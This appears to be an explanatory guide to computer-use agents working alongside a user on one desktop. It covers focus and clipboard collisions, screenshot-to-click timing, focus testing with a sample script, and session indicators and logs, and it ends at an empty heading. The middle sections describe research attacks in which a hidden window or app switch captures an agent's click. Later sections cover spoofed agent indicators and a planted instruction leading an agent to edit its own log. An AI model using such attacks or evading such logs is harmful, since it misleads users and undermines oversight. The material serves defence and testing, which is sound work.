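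According to the tool instructions in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), the tools check the target window before each input and report what changed afterwards, but input from outside the tools makes the agent's references to controls unreliable. That includes the user's own typing. It is safer for the user and the agent to work on separate copies, or on different sections at different times, than to rely on the agent to notice the user's changes.

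When the user and the agent share a clipboard, each can overwrite what the other has copied. If the agent copies an invoice number after the user cuts a paragraph from a letter, the user will paste the invoice number instead and may lose the paragraph. The agent should type short values or set them directly instead of pasting them. *TClone* avoids the problem by giving each copy of the desktop its own clipboard, cursor and input stream, which is one benefit of a separate session.

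Two agents on one desktop can also interfere with each other. According to Cua, all sessions share one screen, keyboard and focus, and the driver accepts native input one action at a time. This keeps the agents' keystrokes from getting mixed together, but a task usually takes several actions, and another agent can act between them. One agent can select the Amount field, a second can select the Supplier field in the same window, and the first can then type 1450.00 as the supplier's name. Naming the field in the same call as the text reduces this risk, but the second agent can still open a different invoice between the first agent's calls.

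OpenAI says several agents can work in parallel on a Mac without interfering with the user's work in other apps. It doesn't promise that two agents can share one accounting window. Giving each app to only one agent at a time avoids most collisions between agents.

### The gap between the look and the click

An agent chooses its action from a view of the screen that may be out of date. While the model is reasoning, a page can finish loading, a notification can cover a button, or the user can open a different invoice. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

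*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks in a Linux virtual machine. The gap between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Newer models may be faster, and ten tasks are a small sample. Nous Research says that delivering an accessibility action takes 20 milliseconds or less, so almost all of the gap comes from the model, and a faster driver would hardly help.

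No attacker is necessary for this to cause errors. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, 88 of 335 failures occurred because the agent's evidence didn't match the live interface. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four ways in which timing can spoil an action:

- **Missed:** The relevant information disappears before the agent sees it.
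- **Stale:** Newer information is available, but the agent acts on an old observation.
- **Invalidated:** The action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives.
- **Late:** The action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

They tested these on five small tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon or typing a login code that expires. Each task ran with the screen paused while the agent reasoned, and again with the screen live. In the balloon task, one agent succeeded every time with the screen paused and failed every time with it live, although its clicks met the deadline. They then compared three responses to a change on the screen. The figures are successes in 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

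| What changed while the model was reasoning | Keep the old action | Run the model again | Update only the position or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moved the button | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

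Running the model again took up to 6.1 seconds longer, and by then a drifting balloon had moved again. Updating the pending action typically took about a millisecond. But Chen and Wang wrote the updates specifically for each task and were testing their own controller. Office software also behaves more like the cases in the last three rows than like a drifting balloon, so running the model again will often be enough.

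Updating the position is safe only if the action still makes sense. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses while the agent is reasoning, so the agent has to decide again. Likewise, if the user opens another supplier's record during the invoice job, a driver that finds the Save button's new position will still save the wrong record.

### Attacks on the gap and checks before the click

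An attacker can cause such a change on purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a malicious Android app that shows the agent a harmless screen and then switches to a sensitive app, which receives the agent's tap. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in a different paper also called *Mind the Gap*, first studied the problem for language-model agents in general, which read a file or record with one tool and change it with another. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), they used 66 tasks, and their combined defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

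On the desktop, Xu had a hidden window appear over a "Place Order" button one second after the agent's screenshot. Claude clicked the hidden window in all 45 trials. GPT-4o clicked it in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none, but their rates were lower only because Xu had positioned the window for Claude's clicks and the other models aimed slightly lower on the screen. The attack requires malicious software to be running already in the user's session. Such software can do plenty of harm without an agent, but the agent's click could give it an approval it couldn't get by itself.

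*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one kind of page change. Three agents that addressed page elements instead of screen positions could handle pop-ups and shifting layouts. They still failed when a price changed or a code expired, because the button was still there but pressing it was no longer the correct action.

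Jiang and colleagues then added a check immediately before each action to one of the agents. The check recorded changes to the page while the model was reasoning, and cancelled the action if it found any. No failures occurred in ten runs of each of the same 14 cases. Warning the agent about page changes in its instructions made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. It can stop an agent because an advertisement has refreshed, so a busy page may cause many unnecessary interruptions.

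Xu's check for desktops compares a new screenshot with the earlier one, first around the click target and then across the rest of the screen, and looks for suspicious new windows. It intercepted all 180 attacks in the main test and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs. It added less than 0.1 seconds per action. It caught almost none of the attacks that placed an invisible layer over a web page, because the two screenshots looked the same.

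This check would need changes for a shared desktop because it cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the target area changes. On a 1920 × 1080 display, that is about 4,150 pixels, or a 64 × 64 square. A user scrolling the letter would exceed this at once, so the agent would get little done. Comparing only the agent's window would avoid the problem, but it would miss a separate window placed on top unless the driver also checked for one.

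Cua offers a narrower protection for clicks based on screenshots. For apps without a useful accessibility tree, its optional perception extension divides a screenshot into labelled regions. Every click on a region must include the identifier of the screenshot that the region came from. The driver accepts each screenshot for only one action and rejects it after 60 seconds, so the agent must take a new one for every click.

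The time limit catches cases such as an agent returning to an old picture after waiting for an approval. It doesn't remove the ordinary gap, which was at most 13.23 seconds in Xu's ten timed tasks and 35.2 seconds in one later trial with Qwen3.6-plus. An unused picture can already be wrong after five seconds. The extension lengthens the gap by taking time to analyse each picture, from about 2 seconds on a Mac to 8 or 9 on Windows.

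A single operation that checks a condition and acts only if it still holds would close this gap. Jiang and colleagues propose one for browsers, but current browsers don't offer it. On the desktop, a developer can get close by extending the re-check suggested for approvals so that it also covers the supplier, invoice number and amount just before saving. People who use a finished product such as Claude or Codex can't add that check, so they should leave the accounting program alone until the agent is done.

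## Testing whether the agent interrupts the user

A test of whether an agent stays in the background has to check, after every action, both that the action changed the target app and that the user's foreground stayed the same. Checking only the foreground is misleading because an agent that does nothing would also pass. *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses*, Cua's description of how it tests its driver, reports seven background actions that Cua sent to a Linux test app by screen position. None took the foreground, but none worked either, because the app ignored the input.

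Checking only the result is just as misleading, because an agent can enter all three invoices correctly and still take keyboard focus from the user twenty times.

### How Cua scores each action

Cua built small test apps and had its driver operate them. Most have the same six controls: a checkbox, a target to click, a slider, a scrolling area, a text field and a context menu. The driver performs eight actions on them: click, double-click, right-click, drag, scroll, set a value, type, and press Tab.

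The apps show their state in labels such as `slider_value=` and `last_action=`, which change only when the app has handled the input. The test reads the label before and after each action, so it doesn't rely on the driver's success message. It also checks for about 1.5 seconds after the action whether the target window has become frontmost.

The suite has five modes:

- accessibility actions with the app in front
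- accessibility actions with the app in the background
- clicks and typing by position in the window (pixel actions), with the app in front
- pixel actions with the app in the background
- pixel actions by position on the whole screen

The test measures whether the app takes the foreground only in the two background modes. The pixel modes leave out setting a value, and the test doesn't check whether pressing Tab has any effect, so the totals in the results range from six to eight.

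A script chooses every control and action, so a model's mistakes can't affect the score, and faults are easier to trace to the driver. But a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent would choose the right control, such as Save instead of Delete.

### Results by platform

Cua ran these tests on its own driver and test apps. The figures are from July 2026. WPF and WinUI 3 are Microsoft toolkits for Windows apps, WebView2 puts a web page inside a Windows app, and GTK 3 is a Linux toolkit.

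| Test app | Background route | Actions that took the foreground | Actions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppKit, macOS | Accessibility | 0 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| WPF, Windows | Accessibility | 2 of 8 | About 5 of 7 |
| WPF, Windows | Pixel | 1 or 2 of 7 | No total given |
| WinUI 3, Windows | Accessibility | 0 of 7 | No total given |
| WebView2, Windows | Accessibility | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Electron, Windows | Accessibility | 0 of 8, after a correction | 5 of 7 |
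| GTK 3, Linux | Accessibility | 1 of 8 | Left-click, setting a value and typing |
| GTK 3, Linux, simulated display | Pixel | 0 of 7 | None |
| Electron, Linux | Accessibility | 2 of 8 | Click, drag and typing |
| Electron, Linux | Pixel | 6 of 7 | Double-click only |

macOS has the best results. The AppKit app also stayed in the background during pixel actions, and Cua found no focus stealing in its other three Mac test apps. Electron on Linux has the worst, since pixel actions took the foreground six times and only one of them did its job. Someone using an Electron app there should keep the agent to accessibility actions or give it a separate desktop.

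The GTK 3 result on a simulated display doesn't apply to ordinary Linux desktops. When Cua repeated the pixel actions on a real X11 display server, they worked and focus didn't change. A test therefore has to run on the kind of desktop the agent will use.

Some of Cua's figures conflict. In its Windows summary, Cua says background operation "HOLDS" on WPF, but the table beneath lists two actions that took the foreground. For accessibility actions in Electron on Linux, the table gives two of eight, but a later note gives one. It's safer to plan for the higher figure in both cases.

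### How a fault in the test made Electron look bad

Cua originally recorded that Electron on Windows took the foreground in seven of eight accessibility actions, but most of those results came from a mistake in the test.

The test program showed a dashboard next to the Electron app and tried to bring the dashboard back to the front before each action. But the Windows command it used only changed which window was on top, without making the dashboard active. Once an action had activated the Electron app, the test found that app still active after every later action and counted a new interruption each time.

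Cua fixed this by making Paint the foreground app before every action. In the repeat run, Electron did not take the foreground during any of the eight actions. A log recorded that Paint was in front before each one, and a frame from the recording showed actions taking effect while Electron stayed in the background. The published video still showed the old score in July.

The Linux tests had the same fault. After the repair, the accessibility result for GTK 3 fell from three of eight to one.

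Cua reports repeating the accessibility runs for Electron and GTK 3, but doesn't mention repeating the WPF runs or the pixel run for Electron on Linux. If that pixel run came from the faulty version, its six interruptions could also be one interruption counted six times. That possibility is a good reason not to reject a driver based on that figure alone.

A tester can avoid the error by bringing a separate app to the front and confirming that it is active before each of the agent's actions. If the app isn't active, the trial doesn't count. A single check after the action can't show whether the foreground changed.

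A test can also miss interruptions if it starts when Windows reports no foreground window, as may happen after someone disconnects from a remote desktop. If the test checks only whether the target app is in front, every action will pass.

Software developers sometimes use a "canary" test for this, a simple check that must pass before the results of other tests can be trusted. *Add canary system test checking if Stage receives focus on show* (Kostyra, 2025) discusses one for JavaFX, a Java toolkit, which checks that a newly opened window gets the focus. Another developer found that it failed on a new version of macOS unless he ran it with the `--no-daemon` option, and suspected that Apple had tightened its rules on background processes. On such a machine, other focus tests could give wrong results even if the software they test has no fault.

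Cua also found an error in how its test chose where to click. The test converted hand-entered positions with a formula that relied on the same assumptions as the driver. On high-resolution Mac screens, a click meant for the centre of the display went to a corner, and the whole-screen runs all missed this. Cua found the bug with a separate test that took the position directly from the screenshot, as an agent would.

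### What the frontmost window doesn't show

Checking the frontmost window for 1.5 seconds catches an app that comes forward and stays there. It can miss several other kinds of interruption.

Brief changes are the most important. Cua doesn't say how often it checked which window was in front, but its dashboard updated about five times a second. If that check ran at the same rate, it would catch a change lasting 33 milliseconds about one time in six. A driver can also undo the change before its command finishes, so a test that starts checking afterwards will miss it. For example, according to Cua's *FAQ*, Chrome activates itself when the driver opens a web address in it, and a guard then puts the previous app back in front.

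The user's keystrokes can go to the wrong app during that gap. Cohen (כהן), in *I had a focus guard. macOS Tahoe walked through it three times*, describes a similar guard in Safari MCP, a tool that lets agents use the user's signed-in Safari browser. The guard sent macOS a request to reactivate the user's app but didn't wait for the app to become active, so for 5 to 50 milliseconds, whatever the user typed went to Safari.

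Focus can also move within one app. In the forum thread *Cursor loses focus in chat input when in-editor browser is active*, a user reports that the chat box stops accepting text mid-sentence while an agent uses the browser panel in the same editor. Cursor is the frontmost app throughout, so a test that checks only the app or its main window would miss this. It would also miss a Mac app that becomes active without its window coming forward, as happens with Bonacci's driver.

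The pointer can jump to a button and back without the active window changing. The screen can also switch to another virtual desktop, and a window title doesn't show which desktop the user is on. Cua says its driver can operate AppKit windows on another Mac desktop without switching to it. A tester can check this by moving the target app to a second desktop for a few trials.

A check can also miss delayed interruptions. If an accounting program takes three seconds to save an entry and then shows a warning, a check that ends after 1.5 seconds will miss the warning.

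Cua's newer tests check for more kinds of interruption. According to Cua, a background test now passes only if the focus, window order, real pointer and foreground app all stay untouched. Cua doesn't say how brief a change these tests can detect. A test also passes if the driver correctly refuses an action it can't perform, so a pass doesn't always mean the driver can perform that action in the background.

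Cua keeps video and logs from these runs, but its contributor guide, *Development*, says local test records should stay out of the public repository unless someone turns them into a lasting test file or document. The test apps and code are public, so outsiders can check a result by rerunning the test.

### A typed-text test

A tester can measure the effect on the user more directly by typing known text in one window while the agent works in another, then checking whether all the text appeared in the first window. This test is a suggestion and doesn't come from any of the makers. It needs no access to the driver, so it works with Claude and Codex as well as Cua.

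The untested script below types 1,296 four-letter words in a fixed order and logs the time and the pointer's position before each word. It uses PyAutoGUI, a free Python library that sends keystrokes through the global input stream. If the script sent keystrokes directly to the text editor instead, the test would always pass, even if the agent took focus.

```python
import csv, itertools, time
import pyautogui

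pyautogui.PAUSE = 0
time.sleep(10)  # time to click into the empty document

with open("typed.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    log = csv.writer(f)
    for letters in itertools.product("bejkru", repeat=4):
        word = "".join(letters)
        x, y = pyautogui.position()
        log.writerow([time.time(), word, x, y])
        pyautogui.write(word + " ", interval=0.05)
```

The script types only letters and the agent in the invoice job types only amounts, so a digit in the document came from the agent, and letters such as "bejk" in the accounting program came from the script. The script leaves out Q and W because they could quit the editor or close its window if the Command key were stuck down.

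1. Open the accounting program with a practice company, because stray letters may end up in it.
2. Open an empty plain-text document in a different program and turn off autocorrect.
3. Approve the apps the agent needs, and give it enough practice invoices to keep it busy for more than five minutes.
4. Start the agent, then the script, and click into the document within ten seconds. On a Mac, the terminal app that runs the script needs the Accessibility permission.
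5. Leave the mouse and keyboard alone until the script finishes.
6. Compare the document with the words in `typed.csv`, and check the entries in the accounting program.

| What the tester finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Letters missing from the document and present in the accounting program | The accounting program took the focus |
| Letters missing from both | Another window took them, or they got lost while the focus changed |
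| Digits in the document | The agent's typing went to the user's window |
| All the letters present, but some in the wrong place | Something moved the insertion point |
| A change in the logged pointer position | The agent moved the real pointer |
| A complete document but no invoices entered | The agent didn't work, so the test proves nothing |

The last result could happen with Claude, which "generally waits" while the user is typing, so five minutes of steady typing may keep it waiting the whole time. Pausing the script for a few seconds after every twenty words gives Claude a chance to act and is closer to how a person writes a letter.

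The script types faster than most people, which makes the test more sensitive. With 50 milliseconds between keys, a 33-millisecond loss of focus coincides with a keystroke about two times in three, and a 5-millisecond loss about one time in ten. The test can miss a single brief interruption, but a driver that causes one on every click will soon leave gaps in the text.

The script reads the pointer's position only once per word, so a screen recording is useful for showing the pointer jumping away and back between readings, or a brief switch to another virtual desktop. PyAutoGUI generally can't type into native Wayland windows on Linux, so a person may have to type out a printed text instead.

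### Checking the typed-text test

Before trusting a test that finds no interruption, the tester should check that it can detect one. The easiest way is to click on the accounting program for a second while the script runs, then click back into the document. A few words should be missing from the document. If none are, the script is probably sending its text directly to the editor.

Cua does something similar with Cua-Bench, its collection of tasks for measuring agent performance. In the conference talk *Computer-Use 2.0*, Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt (2026) describe having agents try to cheat or break each task before adding it to the collection. They also mention about eight test apps that Cua uses to check the driver before a release.

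The tester also needs to run the script without the agent, because other software can take the focus. In *SecurityAgent stealing keyboard focus on macOS 26 Tahoe*, a post on Apple's developer forum, an administrator traces interruptions to a company's device-management software, which checked a setting every 15 minutes. Each check caused SecurityAgent, a part of macOS, to take the keyboard focus. Users had reported interruptions at 10:13, 10:58, 11:13 and 11:43, and the logs showed SecurityAgent running at those times. In another thread, *SecurityAgent taking focus for plugin in macOS 26.1*, a user describes losing focus every few minutes and getting it back seconds later.

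On a Mac like that, a half-hour test could record two interruptions that the agent didn't cause. Running the script for at least half an hour without the agent should reveal them. If letters go missing only while the agent is working, the times in `typed.csv` can help match each gap to an action in the agent's transcript.

The user can also open the agent's target app during a job and see whether it stays in front. This tests for the opposite problem, in which the software takes the user away from a window they chose. Cohen's guard had this problem. It ran every three seconds, when Safari MCP checked the name of a Safari window. If the user had deliberately switched to Safari, the guard treated this as stolen focus and hid the browser.

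### How many clean trials are enough

As with the injection attacks, if each action has the same independent probability p of interrupting the user, the probability of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The last column shows what each bound would mean for a job with 30 actions.

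| Clean trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound per action | Chance of at least one interruption in 30 actions, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 78% |
| 299 | 1% | 26% |

Eight actions without an interruption therefore don't rule out an agent that interrupts the user in almost a third of its actions. Even after 299 clean trials, the tester can't rule out a one-in-four chance of an interruption during a short invoice job. These figures are upper bounds, so the real rate may be much lower, or zero.

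The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who restarts after each failure and stops at the first run of 59 clean actions will eventually approve a driver that often interrupts people. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials to give the same 5% bound. The formula also applies to other pass-or-fail tests, including trials of the stop command.

A script can run 299 trials at five seconds each in about 25 minutes. Users of Claude or Codex can instead count the actions recorded in the agent's transcript during a typed-text test.

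### Why a clean result doesn't carry over to other apps

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and all measure the same rate. Cua's trials don't fit this well, because Cua tried eight different actions once each. In GTK 3, only setting a value took the foreground. The average of one in eight doesn't help someone whose agent often sets values, since setting a value may take the foreground every time.

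It's therefore better to test each kind of action separately. If the invoice job consists of reading a window, setting a field and pressing Save, 59 trials of each make 177, which take about 15 minutes. The tester should also include events that are rare in normal work but likely to raise a window, such as a duplicate invoice number or a warning about a missing supplier.

Repeating one action in the same app eventually adds little information. If Save works through the accessibility tree and the program hasn't raised its window after ten clicks, the thousandth click will probably have the same result. Those clicks provide almost no evidence about a different program, which may ignore the accessibility action and need the foreground. In Cua's results, Electron and GTK 3 differ on the same operating system, and Electron differs between Windows and Linux.

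Testing ten copies of an invoice form in one program tests only that program. Running five trials in each of twelve programs is a better way to find out which ones cause trouble, but five trials are too few to show that any one program has a low interruption rate. The overall rate would also depend on which twelve programs the tester chose.

Cua's FAQ suggests a check that takes about five minutes, in which the agent opens Calculator, multiplies 17 by 23, and should get 391 without Calculator ever coming to the front. This is a good way to find out whether the driver works at all, but the agent only has to press labelled buttons, which is about the easiest thing to do in the background. The check would miss a problem with the shortcut Command-L, which, according to the FAQ, takes the focus even when the driver sends it to a browser in the background.

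Cua found further differences when it tried commercial apps. With about eight Finder windows open, a click aimed at a file in one window went to another window that covered it. In System Settings, the driver reported typing in the search field, but no search took place. Microsoft Edge stayed behind Notepad through all five of Cua's clicks, which included a double-click and a right-click. By the formula, five trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

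The only reliable way to find out how an accounting program behaves is therefore to test it on the computer where the agent will run. An update can make the result invalid. Cohen found that macOS Tahoe changed Safari so that loading a new address brought the browser to the front. After an update to the operating system, the accounting program or the agent, the tester should repeat the typed-text test before letting the agent work in the background while the user types a letter.

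## Showing that an agent session is running

An agent that passes the typed-text test is almost unnoticeable to the user, whether it is entering invoices, waiting for an answer or working in the wrong app. So the user needs a session indicator, a visible sign that an agent is operating the computer.

The indicator should show which agent is active, which app it is operating, whether it is acting or waiting, and how to stop it. For the invoice job, a strip along the edge of the screen with the words "Claude · Accounts · working · Esc to stop" would be enough. This list is a suggestion and doesn't come from any of the makers.

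Showing the app's name helps the user avoid opening the accounting program while the agent is halfway through an entry. The indicator should also show the agent's status, because an agent stuck on an approval otherwise looks the same as a busy one, and the user may come back from lunch to find no invoices entered. "Waiting" should mean that the agent is waiting for the user. In Xu's timed tasks, about 6.5 seconds passed between each screenshot and the action that followed, so an indicator that switched off while the model was reasoning would be off for most of the job. The indicator should also stay on while the agent is only reading, since even reading a mailbox carries a privacy risk.

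### Notifications, persistent signs, window marks and logs

A notification appears when a session starts or finishes, then disappears. The user can see it in any app, but may miss it if they are out of the room or in the middle of a sentence. Turning on Do Not Disturb keeps private messages out of the agent's screenshots, but it can also silence the agent's notifications. On a Mac, the user can allow notifications from the agent's app while Do Not Disturb is on.

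A persistent sign, such as a menu bar icon or a floating panel, stays on screen for the whole session, so the user can check at any time whether the agent is running. This is the most important kind of sign for background work.

A mark on the affected window, such as a coloured border or a cursor for the agent, shows exactly where the agent is working. If another window covers the affected one, it hides the mark too. The mark is most useful when the user brings the affected window to the front and needs to know at once that the agent is still using it.

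A log can't warn anyone, but it may be the only help when the user finds a wrong entry a week later.

### What Claude, Codex, Cua and OpenWork show

The table uses the makers' descriptions, along with MacRumors' report on the locked-screen overlay and MacStories' review of Codex's cursor.

| Sign | When the user can see it | Agent and app | Acting or waiting | How to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's notices, terminal version | Briefly, at the first use in each turn and at the end | Claude, but no app | Only that Claude has finished | Esc |
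| "Codex is Using Your Mac" | On a locked Mac | Codex, no app reported | None reported | Any key or click |
| Codex's virtual cursor | While the target window is visible | App, by position | Wiggles while the model is thinking | None described |
| Cua's drawn cursor on Windows | While the target window is visible | A separate cursor for each agent; app, by position | Where the agent is about to act | None described |
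| OpenWork's floating panel | During the session | OpenWork, the app and the window | Pause and Resume buttons | Stop button |

Claude Code's first notice is "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop." In May 2026, this notice appeared when Claude acquired a lock that keeps other sessions from using the computer. It now appears the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. This is an improvement because a session now keeps the lock until it exits, so a session left open all day might otherwise produce only one notice.

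The terminal version has two signs that a session is running that are more noticeable than its notifications. The user's other apps disappear while Claude works. The terminal window stays visible, so the user can follow the session there, but the model can't see it because Anthropic leaves it out of Claude's screenshots.

The background mode, which is part of the desktop app, has neither of these signs, and it's unclear whether it shows the notice. Anthropic's help page describes a permission request before Claude takes the full screen, but it doesn't mention any sign while Claude works behind other windows. Android Authority's launch report, *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026), doesn't mention one either.

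Anthropic describes a notification that appears when a session in the desktop app's Code tab finishes a task the user isn't viewing. The user may therefore find out when Claude stops without having known when it started. The app's sidebar can also filter sessions by status, but a user working in another app has to switch to the Claude app to see it.

Claude may show a sign that a session is running even though the documentation doesn't mention one. The user can check by giving Claude a harmless task in TextEdit, switching to another app, and watching the screen for a notice or a menu bar icon. Until then, it's safer to assume that Claude shows no sign.

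Codex has a similar gap. OpenAI's guide describes no persistent sign for ordinary background work, so the user has only the virtual cursor, which the letter's window can cover. The overlay that MacRumors reported appears on a locked Mac, when the user is probably in another room. It helps a colleague who wants to know why the computer is busy.

According to Bonacci, Cua's driver on Windows paints the agent's cursor in a transparent window that spans all the monitors and lets the user's clicks pass through. This window stays close to the target window in the stacking order, so an app that covers the target will usually cover the cursor too. Each agent can have its own cursor, which helps when two agents are working in different windows. However, the cursor is only a drawing, so its movement doesn't prove that the app received anything. For example, the driver may press Save through the accessibility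 tree while the cursor just shows where the button is.

OpenWork comes closest to the suggested list. Its panel shows the app, the window and whether the agent is approved only to read or also to click. OpenWork also pauses idle sessions after two minutes, and only the user can resume them from the panel. Its documentation doesn't specify whether the panel stays visible over a full-screen app.

### Who should draw the sign

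The agent's own app can show the most informative sign that a session is running, because it can include the current job and whether the agent needs an answer from the user. But the sign may vanish if the app crashes. If a separate driver still has actions queued, it could keep making changes in an accounting program, for example, after the sign has gone.

An attacker can also imitate a sign, which is called spoofing. A web page can show a box with the words "Claude has finished", and a malicious program can cover the real panel with a false one. An agent that can click anywhere might also drag the panel off the screen. OpenWork refuses to operate its own windows, which helps with dragging but not with spoofing.

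A trusted display is a part of the screen that ordinary programs can't hide or imitate. Signs that the operating system draws come closer to this than signs that an ordinary program draws, but a full-screen program can still show a picture of a menu bar or taskbar.

### What macOS shows

macOS shows a sign when a program captures the screen. According to BGR's *What That Purple Dot On Your MacBook Screen Is Trying To Tell You*, a purple dot near the Control Center icon means that an app is recording the screen or the system audio. Apple's *Use Control Center on Mac* lists only system audio for purple. Doron, in *Sequoia 15.1 new screen recording (purple) indicator in Control Center*, a post on Apple's developer forum, pointed out the same omission.

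Programs can't easily get around this sign. Bartender, a utility that rearranges the menu bar, triggers it by reading the menu bar area. Bartender's *macOS purple menu bar item* says the sign "cannot be hidden or disabled".

The purple dot is still a poor indicator of an agent, because it shows that an app is capturing the screen, not that an agent is controlling the computer. Codex works mainly through the accessibility tree, and an agent that reads and presses buttons this way may not capture the screen. The dot can also be on when no agent is running, as with Bartender. During a video call, the meeting app may already have turned it on. Apple shows only one dot at a time, so the green camera dot may replace the purple one.

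According to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, macOS shows an alert when an app first tries to control the Mac through Accessibility. The user then has to grant permission in the settings. Apple's list of privacy indicators doesn't include one for later use of that permission, so an agent can click months after it was approved without macOS showing anything.

In macOS 27, companies can no longer silently grant the Accessibility permission on the Macs they manage, according to a developer's post, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. The user gets a prompt with "Allow" already selected and can decline. Employees will learn from the prompt that a program may control the Mac, but they still won't know when it is doing so.

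### The Windows taskbar

In November 2025, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced that users would be able to manage agents from the Windows taskbar and receive questions and updates through "secure notifications". Windows Latest's *Windows 11 taskbar agents* (2026) reported that support for agents on the taskbar arrived in a near-final test version on 17 April 2026.

An icon appears on the taskbar while an agent is active, and the user can hover over it to see the agent's progress, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11's Taskbar and search box is about to get an agentic upgrade*. AllThings.How's *How to use AI agents from the Windows 11 taskbar* describes a green tick for a finished task and a yellow exclamation mark for an agent that needs an answer or access to files. Together, these indicators cover most of the suggested list.

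But the taskbar icon appears only if the agent's developer connects the agent to Windows. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* explains that outside developers do this through system interfaces and that the feature is off by default. Anthropic's guides to computer use cover Windows but don't mention the feature. So an agent may be running even when the taskbar shows no icon for it. Full-screen programs and an automatically hidden taskbar can also hide the icon. The progress report presumably comes from the agent too, so a faulty agent could appear to be waiting while it is still clicking.

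Ideally, the operating system would show an indicator whenever a program sends synthetic input or changes another app through accessibility APIs, and the agent would supply only the task description. Until then, a developer can approximate this by having the driver control the indicator. The driver would show it, check that it is on the screen, and only then deliver the first action. If the indicator disappeared, the driver would refuse further input. Cua's driver already draws its own cursor, so a crash in the chat program shouldn't remove the cursor while the driver is still working.

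### Whether people notice the sign

The most relevant evidence on human attention is older and comes from webcams and browsers. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee et al., 2015) tested whether people noticed the light that shows a laptop's camera is on. Among people working on the computer, 45% noticed it, compared with 5% of those who sat in front of the computer but worked on paper. With a new on-screen indicator, the figures rose to 93% and 59%.

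This is evidence for using a clear on-screen sign rather than a tiny dot. But the participants saw the new indicator during a short experiment, and someone who sees the same sign every day for months will probably notice it less.

People are even worse at noticing that a sign is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 bank customers to log in to their bank's website. When the researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, no participant withheld their password. They then removed a personal picture the bank normally displayed to prove its site was genuine. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

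The second result is also a warning about spoofing. Most users probably wouldn't notice a fake agent panel, even if each had chosen a secret picture for the real one so that a fake would look wrong. They probably also wouldn't notice an agent acting with no indicator at all. Since users can't reliably catch this by watching, the driver should allow the agent's input only while the indicator is showing.

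### The objection that constant signs distract

Some users already find the macOS sign irritating. In a thread on Apple's support forum, *Deactivate Screen Capture Module Icon macOS Sequoia 15.2*, one user calls it "a great feature for privacy" but wants to turn it off. The user's software records for about ten seconds every couple of minutes, so the sign repeatedly appears and disappears. In another thread, *How to Disable the purple indicator dot of System Audio Recording*, a user of an audio equaliser complains that the dot appears whenever anything is playing.

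These two anecdotes describe different problems. In the first, a flickering sign irritates the user. An agent that captures a window every few seconds could cause the same irritation, which showing one steady sign for the whole session would avoid. The sign should change only when something changes for the user, such as when the agent needs an answer or asks for the foreground.

The equaliser user sees a sign that is nearly always on, and so will someone who runs agents all day. Such a sign can't alert the user to anything, even if it is made larger, but the user can still check it. For example, a user who is about to open the accounting program can glance at the panel to see whether the agent is using it. This only works if the panel names the app, so a coloured dot is not enough.

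Some people also need a clean screen, for example to show a film or give a presentation. Apple's *Hide privacy indicators on external displays in macOS* describes a sensible compromise for the camera and microphone dots. The user can hide them on an external display while an app is in full screen, but they stay on the Mac's main display. To turn this on, the user must restart into the Mac's recovery system and enter a command, so an ordinary program can't do it unnoticed. An agent's indicator could follow the same rule, with a setting that is easier for the user to turn on but that the agent can't operate.

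### Logs as a record for the user

When a supplier complains about a wrong payment, the user needs to find out what the agent did. In Claude's desktop app, the Verbose view gives the fullest record. The Normal view collapses tool calls into summaries, and the Summary view shows only Claude's final responses and the changes it made. Anthropic suggests Summary for scanning several sessions quickly, but it's a poor record of a disputed payment because the final response is the model's own account of the job.

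Even the Verbose view mainly records what Claude did, not what the accounting program saved. A better log would record the time, the agent, the app and window, the action, what the window contained afterwards, and whether the indicator was showing. Cua's driver includes its cursor in recordings, so a user can see where the agent clicked. Recordings and screenshots keep any private information that was on the screen, so the user should decide in advance how long to store them.

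Microsoft points out that if the agent has its own Windows account, the system can distinguish its work from the user's. Microsoft's other *Ignite 2025* post (2025), for developers, introduced an Agent ID, separate from the user's, so that an administrator can audit each of the agent's actions.

Microsoft's principles for agents include the aim of a tamper-evident log, in which any later change leaves a trace, but Microsoft doesn't describe how far Windows meets that aim. On a shared desktop, the log file usually belongs to the same user account as the agent, so an agent with a shell tool could edit it by mistake or because of a planted instruction. Sending a copy to another computer as the agent works protects the log better.

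### Testing the indicator

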